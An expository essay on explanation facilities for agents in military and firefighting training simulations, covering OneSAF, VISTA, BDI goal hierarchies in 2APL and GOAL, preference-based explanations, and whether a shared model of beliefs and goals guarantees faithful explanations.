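Lane and colleagues reproduce a sample session from OneSAF. The trainee first questions an enemy soldier called Gligoric, who reports at 2:26 that he is unhurt. At 4:16 he reports that he is withdrawing, but when the trainee asks about his health, he reports that he has been killed in action. The trainee then goes back to 2:32 and turns to Private Evans, whose team has orders to clear a room in a post office. Evans is moving into position outside a door and shooting at someone 125 metres away. Lane and colleagues suggest that the trainee suspects Evans's unit of involvement in Gligoric's death.

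Every answer in this session gives a condition, a task or a target, and the trainee has to work out how they connect. Gligoric's answers at 4:16 contradict each other, since he cannot be both dead and withdrawing. Presumably the database held both a task and a health status for that moment, and the explainer reported each without comparing them.

Gomboc and colleagues found that an explainer can answer questions about who, what, where and when from a detailed log. To explain how and why, it also needs the program that produced the behaviour, in a form it can use. They list eighteen questions for the two simulators, such as "What is your health/damage status?" and "How do you execute your task?", but none is a "why" question.

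#### The grenade

OneSAF represented the task of clearing a room as a procedure. The program decides who will throw a grenade, in what order the soldiers will enter and where they will stand. The team moves to the door, one soldier throws the grenade, the team waits for it to explode, and then everyone goes in. The grenade is meant to suppress enemy fire before the team enters, but the procedure includes only the instruction to throw it, not the purpose. The explainer could therefore list the steps but couldn't answer "Why did you throw a grenade into the room?"

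Without the purpose, the explainer also couldn't discuss alternatives. A trainee might ask what else the team could have done to suppress enemy fire, but the procedure included no other way. If the program had represented *suppress enemy fire* as a goal, with the grenade as one way of achieving it, an explainer could have looked for other actions with the same effect. If the program had also included the conditions for each action, the explainer could have explained why the team hadn't chosen a particular alternative.

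Gomboc and colleagues describe the purpose of the grenade as a missing goal, while van Lent and colleagues describe the purpose of the perimeter as missing knowledge about the task. The gap is the same in both programs, where the soldiers carry out a step whose purpose only the designers know. If a programmer adds the goal and the soldier throws the grenade because of it, the designers' purpose is then also the soldier's reason for throwing it.

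#### Other gaps in the simulators

The explainer could not inspect some parts of OneSAF. Programmers had written OneSAF's basic actions directly in Java, including the step that determined the order of entry, so the explainer could not explain why two particular soldiers went in first.

Shooting often had nothing to do with a soldier's task. A separate component aimed and fired whenever a soldier saw an enemy, had ammunition and was allowed to shoot under the rules of engagement. If Evans shoots someone while heading to the post office, he may have done so simply because an enemy had come into view, though an observer would naturally suppose he was clearing the room.

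OneSAF's log didn't record which larger task a unit was performing, so the researchers noted the start and end of each phase themselves and inferred the task from these times and the original plan. This inference is wrong whenever a unit departs from the plan, for example because the enemy has forced it to withdraw.

A log could also mislead by being too detailed. In one sample from Full Spectrum Command, the program created a task and updated it four times within two thousandths of a second. It was only filling in the task's definition, but a literal account would suggest that the character kept changing its mind. The explainer can't ignore all repeated changes, because later in the mission a character might really be indecisive.

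Some complete answers would still be useless to trainees. Simulators typically find routes with versions of A*, a search algorithm that extends the most promising partial route until it reaches the destination. Gomboc and colleagues doubted that an explanation of this search could ever be compelling, because people don't find their way this way.

### Three ways to import a character's behaviour

How much work it takes to explain a character depends on how the simulator represents its behaviour. Core and colleagues distinguish three cases.

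If the simulator's plans state goals and the preconditions and effects of actions, a program can import everything automatically. This approach requires the most from the simulator but is the easiest to maintain, because developers can repeat the import when they change a behaviour.

If the simulator uses if-then rules, a person has to interpret the rules and label their conditions before a program can import them. A rule for firing a weapon might require that the soldier has ammunition, that no friendly soldier is in the way, and that the rule hasn't already run. Having ammunition is a precondition, a friendly soldier in the way is a reason to abort, and the check on whether the rule has run is internal bookkeeping that explanations to trainees should leave out. The labels sit next to the rule, so a developer who edits the rule will probably see them but may not update them.

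If the simulator has only procedures, as with the grenade, someone has to write a second description of the behaviour by hand, and an expert has to supply the missing goals, preconditions and effects. This works with any simulator, but developers have to make every later change twice.

Suppose the developers of the room-clearing task replace the explosive grenade with a smoke grenade that hides the team as it enters, but nobody updates the handwritten description. A trainee who asks about the grenade will still hear that the soldier threw it to suppress enemy fire, and will have no reason to doubt the answer because it sounds sensible. Core and colleagues took this warning from earlier research on expert systems, where hand-coded explanation routines could become inaccurate in the same way.

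### The virtual doctor

Core and colleagues next connected the explainer to a simulation that teaches negotiation. The trainee plays a US Army captain whose unit is planning an operation against insurgents near a clinic. The captain has orders to move the clinic somewhere safer, but Doctor Perez, a virtual character, doesn't want to move. In the sample conversation, the captain says he cannot protect the clinic. The doctor asks whether the Americans are going to attack. When the captain says yes, the doctor refuses to move and goes back to his patients.

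The simulation represented the doctor's physical actions, such as treating patients, with preconditions and effects. The researchers could import these almost automatically, apart from some bugs in the model that the import exposed. Hundreds of Soar rules governed his reasoning and use of language, and the researchers began with the rules about trust. The doctor's trust in the captain depends on familiarity (how well he feels he knows the captain), credibility (whether he thinks the captain speaks the truth) and solidarity (whether he feels they share goals).

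In the after-action review, an automated tutor asks the trainee to pick a line where he could have done better. He picks the one where he admitted to the attack, and the tutor tells him to question the doctor about it. The trainee first asks, "What is your negotiation stance?", and the doctor replies that the negotiation is over and that he refuses to move the clinic. This answer is still a state explanation, but it lets the trainee ask why the negotiation failed. The doctor answers, "I no longer trusted the Captain."

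The trainee then asks what the clinic needs to run in its present location, and learns that it needs supplies, safe patients and the doctor's neutrality, among other things. He also learns that the doctor's neutrality could change if the Americans moved the clinic, and that local people could move it instead. This would have helped him propose a better plan if the conversation had lasted longer, but it doesn't explain the loss of trust.

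The tutor therefore prompts the trainee towards the question he still needs to ask. The trainee asks how his words affected the doctor's solidarity with him, and learns that it decreased. When he asks why, the doctor replies, "The Captain is committing to performing an undesired act." The tutor then explains that admitting to the planned attack lost him the doctor's trust and caused the negotiation to fail. Core and colleagues want trainees to learn to be honest but vague, for instance by saying that they cannot discuss operational plans.

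The last answer goes beyond the doctor's state because it includes what he believed about the captain and how he regarded the act. By the definition used here, it is a reason explanation, although Malle might class part of it as causal history. The belief lowered the doctor's solidarity, which lowered his trust, and the loss of trust ended the negotiation. The doctor's answers explain how his attitude changed, but the trainee has to connect that change with the refusal.

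The explanation also required a lot of manual work. The simulation's log recorded the loss of trust and the failure of the negotiation. To explain the steps between them, the researchers linked the doctor's rules to English paraphrases. If a developer later changed what lowers solidarity, the old paraphrase could remain and no longer match the rule. The researchers had also marked the points worth discussing by hand, and the prototype worked with this one sample conversation.

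Harbers and colleagues gave two different assessments of this second system. In a journal article, they wrote that it still could not explain a character's reasons, because most simulations don't represent goals or the preconditions and effects of actions. In their guidelines, they wrote that it does explain motivations if the simulation represents them, "but this is often not the case".

The journal article's conclusion is correct for OneSAF, where the explainer could not answer any "why" questions, but wrong for the system as a whole, because the doctor does explain why he lost trust. The guidelines describe the system more accurately, though they don't mention that people had to paraphrase the doctor's rules.

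The obstacle is the same in both verdicts, and Gomboc and colleagues had already drawn the practical conclusion from it. They wrote that adding the necessary features to a finished simulator was not feasible without extensively revising it, and recommended that developers represent goals, preconditions and effects from the start. The log should also record the subgoal each planned action serves and the conditions that triggered each reaction.

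### Where VISTA gets its reasons

In 2006, Taylor and colleagues extended the VISTA toolkit with a separate explanation agent. The extended toolkit could answer questions about the performing agent's reasons, even though the explanation agent had no direct access to that agent's decisions. They demonstrated it on TacAir-Soar, the artificial pilot that Debrief had explained.

Taylor and colleagues decided what users should be able to ask by drawing on an earlier study of people using their display and on a general classification of questions from 1978. Some types of question are about the agent's state, such as "How many missiles do you have?", and others are about its reasons, such as "Why didn't you fire your missile?" The system offers only questions that are relevant at the selected moment.

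VISTA gets what the agent is pursuing from the running agent's log, but it gets the purpose of that goal from a written description of the agent's design. The Full Spectrum Command explainer drew more directly on its agent, because the game's own log recorded which larger task each task belonged to. VISTA does more with its information by telling users what a goal is for, which the game's menu never did. But it presents everything in one smooth paragraph, so users can't tell which parts came from the running agent and which came from a description that may be out of date.

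Taylor and colleagues name "agent design rationale" as one of VISTA's sources, but their examples are mostly facts about the agent's structure, such as which goal serves another. These facts help to explain why the pilot is intercepting an aircraft, but not why intercepts have the conditions they do, which is the kind of question the perimeter raised.

Taylor and colleagues also tried the system on six software testers and six engineers who had programmed such agents. Everyone read a description of a correct intercept and then judged recorded missions. In one recording the pilot did everything right, in another it chose the wrong missile, and in a third it began the intercept too early. Half had the version with explanations, and the other half had a reduced display.

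Both groups did well when a mistake was visible in how the pilot flew. The participants with explanations were better at describing what the pilot was thinking, and most of them detected errors more consistently. Their advantage mattered most when the pilot did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reasons. The evidence is weak because only three testers and three engineers used each version. The fuller version also displayed the enemy's range and bearing, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

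## Using one model of beliefs and goals to act and to explain

Anyone who keeps a written description of an agent alongside the agent itself has to change both whenever the behaviour changes. In 2004, van Lent and colleagues proposed avoiding this by replacing the written tasks in their training game with an automated planner, a program that works out which actions will achieve a goal. The game's platoons secured the perimeter of a building by rote, and the explainer could not give the reason. With a planner, developers would supply the basic principles of infantry fighting, and the program would derive the steps for clearing a building from them.

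Suppose one principle were that defenders can escape through any unwatched exit. A planner trying to capture the defenders would therefore put a squad around the building. If a captain asked about the perimeter, the explainer would retrace the planner's steps back to that principle. The same process would produce both the behaviour and the explanation, so the two would be, as van Lent and colleagues wrote, "guaranteed to match".

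They also expected the same principles to apply to many missions and developers to find the behaviour easier to check. The planner might find several ways to reach a goal, which would make the soldiers' behaviour more varied. XPLAIN had already generated a digitalis adviser from medical principles in much this way, but the planner for the soldiers remained a proposal for future work.

The Dutch group developed a simpler version, which goes back at least to *A Cognitive Model for the Generation and Explanation of Behavior* (2008). Designers still write each procedure by hand, but as a goal hierarchy that the agent uses both to choose its actions and to explain them. A purpose can appear in an explanation only if a designer has put it in the hierarchy.

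### From goals to actions and back again

The group borrowed the structure from hierarchical task network planning. Such a planner starts with one general task and keeps dividing tasks into smaller ones until it has only actions that the agent can carry out directly. Because the program specifies how each task breaks down, anyone can trace an action back to the task it came from.

The firefighter has general beliefs, for example that combustion requires oxygen, and beliefs about the present situation, for example that somebody is in the house. The model also contains the rules he uses to infer beliefs about the situation from what he perceives, for example to infer a fire from smoke.

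Suppose he arrives at a fire where there is no water. To produce his behaviour, the program works downwards through the hierarchy:

1. He has the goal of handling the incident.
2. He believes that there is a fire, which activates the goal *extinguish the fire*.
3. He believes that no water is available, which rules out the plan that uses water and selects the one that uses foam.
4. He uses foam.

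To explain the action, the program starts at *use foam* and works upwards, collecting the belief that selected this action (no water), the goal above it (extinguish the fire), the belief that activated that goal (there is a fire), and the top goal (handle the incident). The complete explanation is that he wants to handle incidents and believes there is a fire, so he wants to extinguish it, and he uses foam because there is no water.

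Most of this would be obvious to a trainee. The program leaves out that firefighters want to handle incidents, because everyone in the exercise knows that, and it leaves out the fire if the trainee can plainly see it. The shorter explanation is that the firefighter uses foam because no water is available.

The filter relies on an assumption about what the trainee knows. A commander on the far side of the building might not have seen any flames, and would then need the longer answer. For this reason, a self-explaining agent has to maintain a model of its user, according to *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, the project page of GOAL, another language for programming BDI agents. Harbers and colleagues list such a model as a possible extension of their work.

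#### When an action could serve two goals

A short explanation can also leave out the fact the trainee needs. For example, the firefighter goes to the house both to put water on the fire and to save a victim. When an action serves two goals, the program follows both lines of goals upwards from the action until they meet. For *go to the house*, they meet at *handle the incident*, where the firefighter had to choose between the fire and the victim. The program then explains that choice by citing the firefighter's beliefs that there is a victim and that saving a victim has priority over extinguishing a fire.

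The belief directly above the action was enough to explain the foam, because that action occurs in only one branch. The informative beliefs for the walk to the house are further up, so an explanation that used only the nearest belief would miss them. The rule works as long as nothing interrupts a plan.

### What the program has to make available

A goal hierarchy on paper has to become a running program, and the Dutch group found that this step can easily break the link between acting and explaining. They set four requirements:

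- Explicit concepts: the program must contain the beliefs and goals as items that an explanation can refer to, such as an entry for the belief that there is no water.
- Explicit control: it must also contain the way these items lead to action, including the order of steps and the priority of one goal over another.
- Introspection: the agent must have access to its own beliefs, goals and decisions.
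- Memory: the agent must keep this information, because trainees ask their questions later. By the time of the review the victim is safe, and the belief that someone is in the house has gone.

Introspection was awkward to achieve because the agent programming languages of the time left the necessary information implicit in the program or hid it in the interpreter, the software that runs the program. But the group didn't need full introspection, since the firefighter never uses this information to decide what to do. It only has to be available to an explanation facility when a trainee asks a question.

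They wrote the firefighter in 2APL, a language with explicit beliefs and goals. A typical 2APL rule consists of a goal, a belief and a plan. If the agent has the goal and the belief, it adopts the plan. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) based their general method in *A Methodology for Developing Self-explaining Agents for Virtual Training* on languages that represent an agent's reasoning explicitly in this way.

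Programmers also have to decide which parts of the hierarchy become goals in 2APL and which become plans. The interpreter keeps trying to achieve a goal until the agent has achieved it or explicitly dropped it. If *extinguish the fire* is a goal, the programmer has to make the firefighter drop it when he turns to a victim, whereas the remaining steps of a plan can wait. Goals are more useful for explanation because they stay in the agent's list of goals. In a program made up mostly of plans, it is easy to lose track of which plan an action belongs to.

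### Priorities hidden in the order of the rules

Suppose the firefighter should save victims before he extinguishes fires, unless there is a danger of explosion. In that case he should deal with the fire first, because an explosion could claim many more victims. Three rules for the goal *handle the incident* produce this behaviour:

1. If there is a danger of explosion, extinguish the fire.
2. If there is a victim, save the victim.
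3. If there is a fire, extinguish the fire.

The interpreter tries the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that fits. If a programmer reverses the list, so that the rule about fire comes first and the rule about explosions last, the agent behaves differently even though the rules themselves are unchanged.

| What the firefighter believes | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
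| There is a victim and a danger of explosion | Extinguishes the fire | Saves the victim |
| There is a victim and a fire | Saves the victim | Extinguishes the fire |
| There is a victim, a fire and a danger of explosion | Extinguishes the fire because of the danger of explosion | Extinguishes the fire because there is a fire |

The Dutch group used the combination in the top row to show the problem. With the rules reversed, the firefighter goes to the victim while the building may be about to explode. In the bottom row, he does the right thing in both versions, but with the rules reversed he would also have left the victim for a fire that threatened no explosion.

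Neither version states that a danger of explosion takes priority over a victim. The programmer knew this and ordered the rules accordingly. If a trainee asks why the firefighter walked past a victim, the original program can cite the danger of explosion, because that belief is part of the rule the firefighter followed. It can't add that the danger takes priority unless someone has recorded this elsewhere. MYCIN's numbered rules had the same defect.

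A programmer can make the priority explicit with nested conditions. If there is no danger of explosion, the firefighter saves any victim and then extinguishes any fire; otherwise he extinguishes the fire and then saves any victim. With this nesting, the condition that applies corresponds exactly to the policy. But in the program, *victim* is only a test and *extinguish the fire* is only a command. The programmer has to document separately that the first is a belief and the second a goal.

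Each style therefore omits something an explanation needs. 2APL combines them, with explicit beliefs and goals and step-by-step plans, but the order of its rules for adopting plans still matters. The group had to write into the agent some decisions that the interpreter would otherwise have made implicitly.

### Where to keep the record

The firefighter also needs a record of his decisions. A programmer can add steps to the firefighter's program that store these decisions as beliefs, or have a separate module record them.

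If the recording is part of the agent's program, it can interfere with the agent's behaviour. Suppose the firefighter puts the fire out but, before he can record this, sees a victim and leaves at once. After the rescue he returns to extinguish a fire that is no longer burning, and later steps, such as informing headquarters, may fail. Recording the action before he performs it creates the opposite error. If he sees the victim just after the recording, he will believe that he has put water on the fire when he hasn't, and he will have trouble with the next step.

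In 2APL, a programmer can prevent this by combining several steps into an atomic plan, which the interpreter carries out without interruption. The group's firefighter agent uses foam and records that the fire is out in one such plan. *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey, 2024) quotes another of the group's rules, for an agent whose goal is to monitor something. The agent adopts the subgoal of checking it and, in the same atomic plan, adds this subgoal and the time to a log. Designers choose what to log according to what they want the explanations to contain. An interruption can no longer separate the decision from its record, but a programmer still writes both and could change one without the other.

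A separate module doesn't interfere with the firefighter's plans, but like VISTA's written description, it can fall out of date. A language interpreter that turns beliefs and goals into actions could record each decision as it makes it. This would keep the record and the decision together, but would require modifying the existing platform. The group settled for a compromise in 2APL and concluded that explanation facilities should be part of a platform's design.

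Making the record takes time, wherever it is kept. According to the GOAL page, this may change an agent's behaviour in a real-time system, because the agent takes longer to decide what to do next. Ideally, the agent would behave much the same with the explanation facility on or off.

### Which part of the hierarchy to cite

The filter and the rule for ambiguous actions select what to say in particular cases. For their user studies, Harbers and colleagues needed a more general way to describe the possible explanations of an action. They began with four relations between a goal and the subgoals or actions below it:

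- *all*: the agent must achieve all of them
- *one*: the agent must achieve exactly one of them
- *seq*: the agent must achieve all of them in a particular order
- *if*: the agent must achieve a subgoal only under certain conditions, which means when it has certain beliefs

The firefighter's hierarchy can illustrate all four with the addition of a branch about bystanders:

- Handle the incident (*if*)
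  - Extinguish the fire, if there is a fire (*one*)
    - Use water, if water is available (*seq*)
      - Go to the house, if not there yet
      - Put water on the fire
    - Use foam, if no water is available
  - Save the victim, if there is a victim (*seq*)
    - Go to the house, if not there yet
    - Carry the victim out
  - Protect the bystanders, if there are any (*all*)
    - Close the road
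    - Warn the neighbours

Harbers and colleagues name each type of explanation by its position relative to the action. G stands for a goal, B for a belief, and the number for how many levels up the explanation is. If the firefighter goes to the house in order to use water, he could give any of these answers:

| Type | What it cites | Why did you go to the house? |
|---|---|---|
| G+1 | The goal directly above the action | I wanted to use water |
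| G+2 | The goal two levels above | I wanted to extinguish the fire |
| B+1 | The beliefs one level above | I was not there yet |
| B+2 | The beliefs two levels above | Water was available |
| Gnext | The goal or action that comes after | I wanted to put water on the fire |

All five are true, but they are not equally informative. Harbers and colleagues recommend B+1 together with G+1 as a default, based on what people preferred in their studies. This combination explains the foam well (no water was available, and he wanted to extinguish the fire) but explains the walk to the house poorly (he was not there yet, and he wanted to use water).

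In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues turned three of the types into explanation algorithms for an agent written in GOAL. The first cites the nearest goal above the action, the second cites the belief that enabled the action, and the third cites the next goal or action. All three use only the agent's beliefs and goals and their history. Developers therefore don't have to model anything extra, but if an explanation is poor, there is no separate text they can improve.

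How a designer draws the hierarchy affects the agent's explanations. In Harbers and colleagues' scheme, a goal can have only one kind of relation to the items below it. Suppose that to buy ingredients, an agent takes some money and then either cycles or drives to the shop. Taking money and then travelling is a *seq* relation, while cycling or driving is a *one* relation, so the designer has to add a goal, *go to the shop*, to contain the choice. With G+1, the agent then says that it cycles to the shop because it wants to go to the shop. Harbers and colleagues recommend G+2 for actions with a *one* relation, so that the agent cites its goal of buying ingredients.

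Gnext also depends on how the designer arranges the agent's goals. Someone reporting to a head officer goes to the officer and then gives the new information. If the designer puts these two goals side by side, giving the information is the next goal. The designer can also make going to the officer a subgoal of giving the information, which is then a goal above the action.

#### Five questions in one "why"

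A trainee who asks why a character did something may want to know several things. Harbers and colleagues distinguish five questions, which they illustrate with a phone call to a friend:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What goal did you try to achieve? | I wanted to wish him a happy birthday |
| Why do you want to achieve this goal? | He appreciates phone calls on his birthday |
| Why does this action achieve that goal? | Calling someone allows you to talk to them |
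| Why did you do it at this time? | Today is his birthday |
| Why did you do this and not something else? | I did not have time to visit him |

A goal hierarchy can usually supply the goal and the belief that triggered the action. It may not contain the fact that calling people lets you talk to them, because the agent can make the call without it. Explaining why the agent chose one action over another is even harder. The hierarchy can show that a visit was impossible, but if the caller could have sent an email and chose to call because it seemed more personal, the explanation has to cite that preference. As with the danger of explosion, the program may follow the preference without representing it.

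### Explaining what a character thought the trainee believed

Team members also act on what they think their colleagues believe. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2009) examined how to give agents this ability in *Modeling agents with a theory of mind*. An agent with a theory of mind attributes to others beliefs and goals that can differ from its own and can be wrong.

Suppose a trainee responds slowly to an alarm because the incident is serious and they need time to choose a good strategy. A virtual colleague may take the delay as a sign that there is no hurry, and prepare too slowly. In the review, it can explain that it thought the trainee believed the incident was not serious. The colleague was wrong about the trainee, but its explanation of its own behaviour is correct. The explanation also shows the trainee how their delay looked to the rest of the team, which they would not learn if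 the colleague said only that it had thought there was no hurry.

Harbers and colleagues built two versions, based on rival accounts of how people understand each other. According to theory-theory, people apply general knowledge of how beliefs and goals lead to actions. According to simulation theory, they imagine themselves in the other person's position and work out what they would do. A simulation-type agent can run its own decision process on the beliefs and goals it attributes to someone else. Debrief similarly reran a pilot's decision on an altered copy of the pilot's memory. In a case study, Harbers and colleagues found the simulation approach preferable for developing the agents. They later extended the explanations to include predictions of other agents' actions.

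### Adding the agent's preferences

*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, adds preferences to the goal hierarchy. It follows earlier work on choosing plans by the values they serve, in *No Pizza for You* by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues. *Why Bad Coffee?* uses Malle's term *valuing* for a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome. Malle counts valuings as reasons, alongside beliefs and goals.

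In their example an academic called Jo is visiting another university and wants coffee. He can get it in three places:

| Source | What he needs | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card | Bad | None |
| Ann's office | Ann to be there | Good | None |
| Shop | Money | Very good | High |

Jo cares most about quality, and then about cost and distance. The designer attaches these properties to each option, and the program uses them to choose an option and to explain the choice.

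To answer why Jo performed an action, the program uses the hierarchy and a record of what he did. If the action isn't in the record, the program reports that the question makes no sense. Otherwise it starts with the action's preconditions. It ignores branches in which nothing happened before the action, since these could not have influenced it. For each remaining choice, it adds what made the chosen option possible, what ruled out other options, and Jo's preference for the chosen option over any others he could have taken.

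Suppose Ann is out, a staff card is available and Jo has money, and he goes to the shop. The explanation is that he had money, Ann was not in her office, and he preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. By comparison, Winikoff and colleagues characterise Harbers's mechanism as giving a goal and an enabling belief, for example that Jo wanted coffee and Ann was in her room. That would explain how he could get coffee from the office but not why he chose the office over the shop. In a survey reported in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko found that participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations with valuings.

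The mechanism also covers actions that prepare for others. For example, Jo goes to the kitchen because he has to be there to get coffee from its machine. This resembles Gnext, but Winikoff and colleagues require more than position in a sequence. The earlier action must bring about something the later one requires, and the later one must always come after it. They also omit goals above an action that merely offer a choice between alternatives, because the chosen alternative is more informative. Harbers and colleagues avoided "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop" for a similar reason.

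An explanation can also include failed attempts. If Jo goes to Ann's office for coffee but finds that she has left for a meeting, he goes to the shop instead. When asked why, he can add that he tried to get coffee from the office and failed.

For the firefighter, designers could attach the expected number of victims to each option in a similar way. He would then put out the fire because of a preference that the program represents, and he could cite that preference. The designers would still have to decide how much weight to give each property.

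### Building the record into the agent's engine

Rodriguez and colleagues put the log in the platform that makes the agent's decisions, where the Dutch group thought it belonged. Their design, TriQPAN, divides each decision into five steps: trigger, query, process, action and notify. For example, a request to consider a new goal triggers a decision. The agent looks up the goals it is already pursuing, decides whether to adopt or abandon the new one, and acts on that decision. It then sends a notice of the decision and everything that went into it. This notice can trigger another decision, such as whether to activate the goal. A database stores all the notices in order.

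Rodriguez and colleagues built this design into SARL, an agent programming language, so programmers who use its goals and plans need to write little or no logging code of their own. The design also requires that the same trigger and retrieved information always lead to the same action, so a developer can repeat a decision and compare the result with the stored notice.

Because the database keeps the whole sequence, users can ask about several decisions at once, for example which locations a rescue drone visited and why. They can also have the system keep answering a question as events occur. The answers are not yet in fluent English. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to make them fluent using the algorithms of Winikoff and colleagues.

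### Finding out where the trainee and the agent disagree

Sometimes an explanation puzzles a trainee because they are mistaken about what the agent perceived or how it decides. Researchers have designed a dialogue for such cases, in which a person and an agent each have their own account of the agent's plans, beliefs and observations. One of them asks why the agent did or didn't do something. If the agent did it, the other names the plan that led to the action. Further questions uncover the beliefs that triggered the plan, then the observation or earlier plan that produced each belief. Either party can object that a belief did not hold at that moment. The dialogue ends when they find a disagreement or one of them can conclude that there is none.

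Suppose a trainee can't understand why the firefighter used foam when there was a hydrant in front of the house. The firefighter answers that he believed no water was available, because he had found the hydrant dry. The trainee had assumed that it worked. If the firefighter had mentioned only the lack of water, the trainee might have thought he had overlooked the hydrant.

The researchers defined the dialogue for a deliberately simple BDI language in which every plan has an explicit priority, so the trainee and the agent can also discover that they disagree about which plan comes first. 2APL programs are more complex, and the researchers expect that converting them while keeping the dialogue meaningful to users will take considerable work.

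*Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026) addresses questions of the form "Why did the agent do X rather than Y?" for agents written in AgentSpeak, another BDI language. The user supplies both the event and the alternative. Ex-Plan then reconstructs the context of the decision from a record of the run and from the agent's plans, including what triggers each plan and the conditions under which it applies. If a trainee asked why the firefighter used foam rather than water, such an answer could cite the unmet condition that water be available. Like Debrief, Ex-Plan works out its explanation after the event, but it uses the conditions written in the agent's plans, which Debrief could not read.

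## What a shared model guarantees and what it does not

Van Lent and colleagues expected behaviour and explanations to match if a single source produced both. The Dutch group likewise held that an agent with explicit beliefs and goals can give its actual reasons. Such an explanation would be faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what produced the action, whether or not anyone finds it useful. The argument needs four premises:

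1. The character's action came from explicit beliefs and goals in its program.
2. The explanation cites those same beliefs and goals.
3. Their labels mean what the trainee takes them to mean.
4. The selection of what to cite does not mislead.

An engineer can read the program and its log to check where an action came from and what the explanation cites. Whether a label or a selection misleads also depends on the trainee. All four premises have problems in agents the Dutch group built or in features it recommended.

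### Actions that no goal produced

Besides rules for adopting plans, 2APL has rules for replacing a plan that is already under way. The Dutch group used one of these for when the firefighter sees a victim while fighting the fire. Under this rule, if he believes there is a victim, he interrupts whatever he is doing, saves the victim, and then resumes.

This rule contains a belief and two plans, but no goal. If a trainee asks why the firefighter dropped the hose, the program can correctly answer that he believed there was a victim. The program would be wrong to add that he had weighed the victim against the fire, because the rule includes no such comparison. Another firefighter might have made that comparison and dropped the hose at the same moment.

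A defender of the approach can fairly reply that "I believed there was a victim" is a good reason, and that designers who want the answer to include the comparison can put it in the program. But this means that the premise holds for an action only if the designers made it hold for that action, and choosing a BDI language does not guarantee this.

Some actions should not be explained with reasons. Suppose a developer codes a reflex directly, so that the firefighter ducks when part of the ceiling falls. In Malle's terms, the falling ceiling is presumably a plain cause. An explanation facility that always works up the hierarchy from the current plan would instead produce "I ducked because I wanted to carry the victim out". To avoid this, the facility has to detect actions that did not come from the hierarchy and explain them differently.

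### Beliefs added for the sake of the explanation

Many of the beliefs that trigger actions make uninformative explanations. Harbers and colleagues observe that beliefs about the surroundings, such as which resources are available, usually belong to actions with an *if* or *one* relation. Actions with an *all* or *seq* relation more often depend on beliefs about the agent's own progress, such as having finished the previous step. A trainee learns almost nothing from an explanation such as "I put on my mask because I had not put it on yet".

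Harbers and colleagues therefore suggest adding background beliefs as extra conditions. The character always holds these beliefs, so they don't change its observable behaviour, but they make its explanations more informative. For instance, if developers added "smoke is poisonous" to the conditions for putting on the mask, the firefighter could say that he put it on because smoke is poisonous.

Whether this belief produced the action depends on the test. If someone deletes the belief from the firefighter's memory and reruns the decision, the condition fails and he doesn't put on the mask, so the belief was critical by Debrief's standard. But if someone deletes the condition from the program, he still puts on the mask in every exercise. The developers added the condition only so that he could mention the belief.

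A belief that never changes can still be a reason for acting. Real firefighters never doubt that smoke is poisonous, and that is why they wear masks. But a real firefighter's belief also connects to other things he knows. If he learned that the smoke in a training hall came from a harmless theatre machine, he might leave the mask off. The agent can't revise its belief, because nothing it perceives bears on that belief.

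Testing the agent's behaviour also cannot reveal a mistake in this belief, because the belief cannot affect what the agent does. If a developer wrongly entered that the mask keeps out heat, the firefighter would still put it on at the same moments and would cite heat as the reason. An error in an ordinary belief, such as whether water is available, will eventually make him do something odd.

Broekens and colleagues distinguish explanations that come directly from an agent's behaviour and reasoning, as they say theirs do, from explanations that need additional information. A background belief blurs this distinction because it is additional information that developers store among the agent's working conditions. Storing it there is at least better than keeping it in a separate document. The explanation facility could also word such beliefs as general knowledge about the job, for example "firefighters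 wear masks because smoke is poisonous". This would avoid making a claim about what determined the agent's decision.

### One behaviour, two hierarchies

A designer can change a character's explanations without changing its behaviour, as with the two versions of the virtual negotiator. Harbers and colleagues illustrate this with an abstract hierarchy in which an action can be put in either of two places. If all the relations involved are *seq*, the character carries out the same actions in the same order either way, but the goal directly above the action is different.

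Suppose a firefighter deals with a kitchen fire in four steps, and two designers group the steps under the same two goals:

| Step | Goal above it, first designer | Goal above it, second designer |
|---|---|---|
| Shut off the gas | Contain the fire | Contain the fire |
| Close the kitchen door | Contain the fire | Search the house |
| Go upstairs | Search the house | Search the house |
| Look in the bedrooms | Search the house | Search the house |

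When a trainee asks why the agent closed the door, one version answers that it wanted to contain the fire, and the other that it wanted to search the house. The first answer might teach the trainee that a closed door slows a fire, and the second that someone who goes upstairs should protect their way back. Both answers accurately reflect the structure of the program that gave them, but what the trainee learns depends on where a designer happened to draw the line between two goals.

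A defender can point out that the two firefighters may act differently once something unexpected happens. Suppose the commander reports that everyone has left the house, and the designers have written the agent to drop goals that have become pointless. The firefighter who closes the door to contain the fire will still close it, while the one who closes it as part of the search will not. The explanation then gives the trainee true information about what the firefighter would have done in other circumstances. People distinguish each other's motives in much the same way.

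This defence works only if the program allows a character to have one of the two goals without the other. If the search always follows the containment, no exercise could distinguish the two firefighters, and their different answers reflect only how the designers grouped the steps. Harbers and colleagues conclude that designers should choose meaningful goals and structure the hierarchy carefully. Designers could also test the structure by cancelling each goal in turn and asking an experienced firefighter whether the character should still close the door.

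### Labels that mean less than they seem to

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) attacked a widespread habit in his field of naming parts of programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then taking the names as evidence of what the programs did. He wrote that a researcher who does this "is (until proven innocent) merely begging the question", in a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces from a later essay by Melanie Mitchell. McDermott advised calling a program's main loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding.

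The warning applies to BDI agents, whose programming languages have "goal" and "belief" built into them. Suppose a developer renames every item in the firefighter's program, so that *there is a victim* becomes B17 and *save the victim* becomes G04. The firefighter behaves exactly as before, but explains that he took action A09 because of B17. Only the way the program uses B17 could justify printing "there is a victim" in its place.

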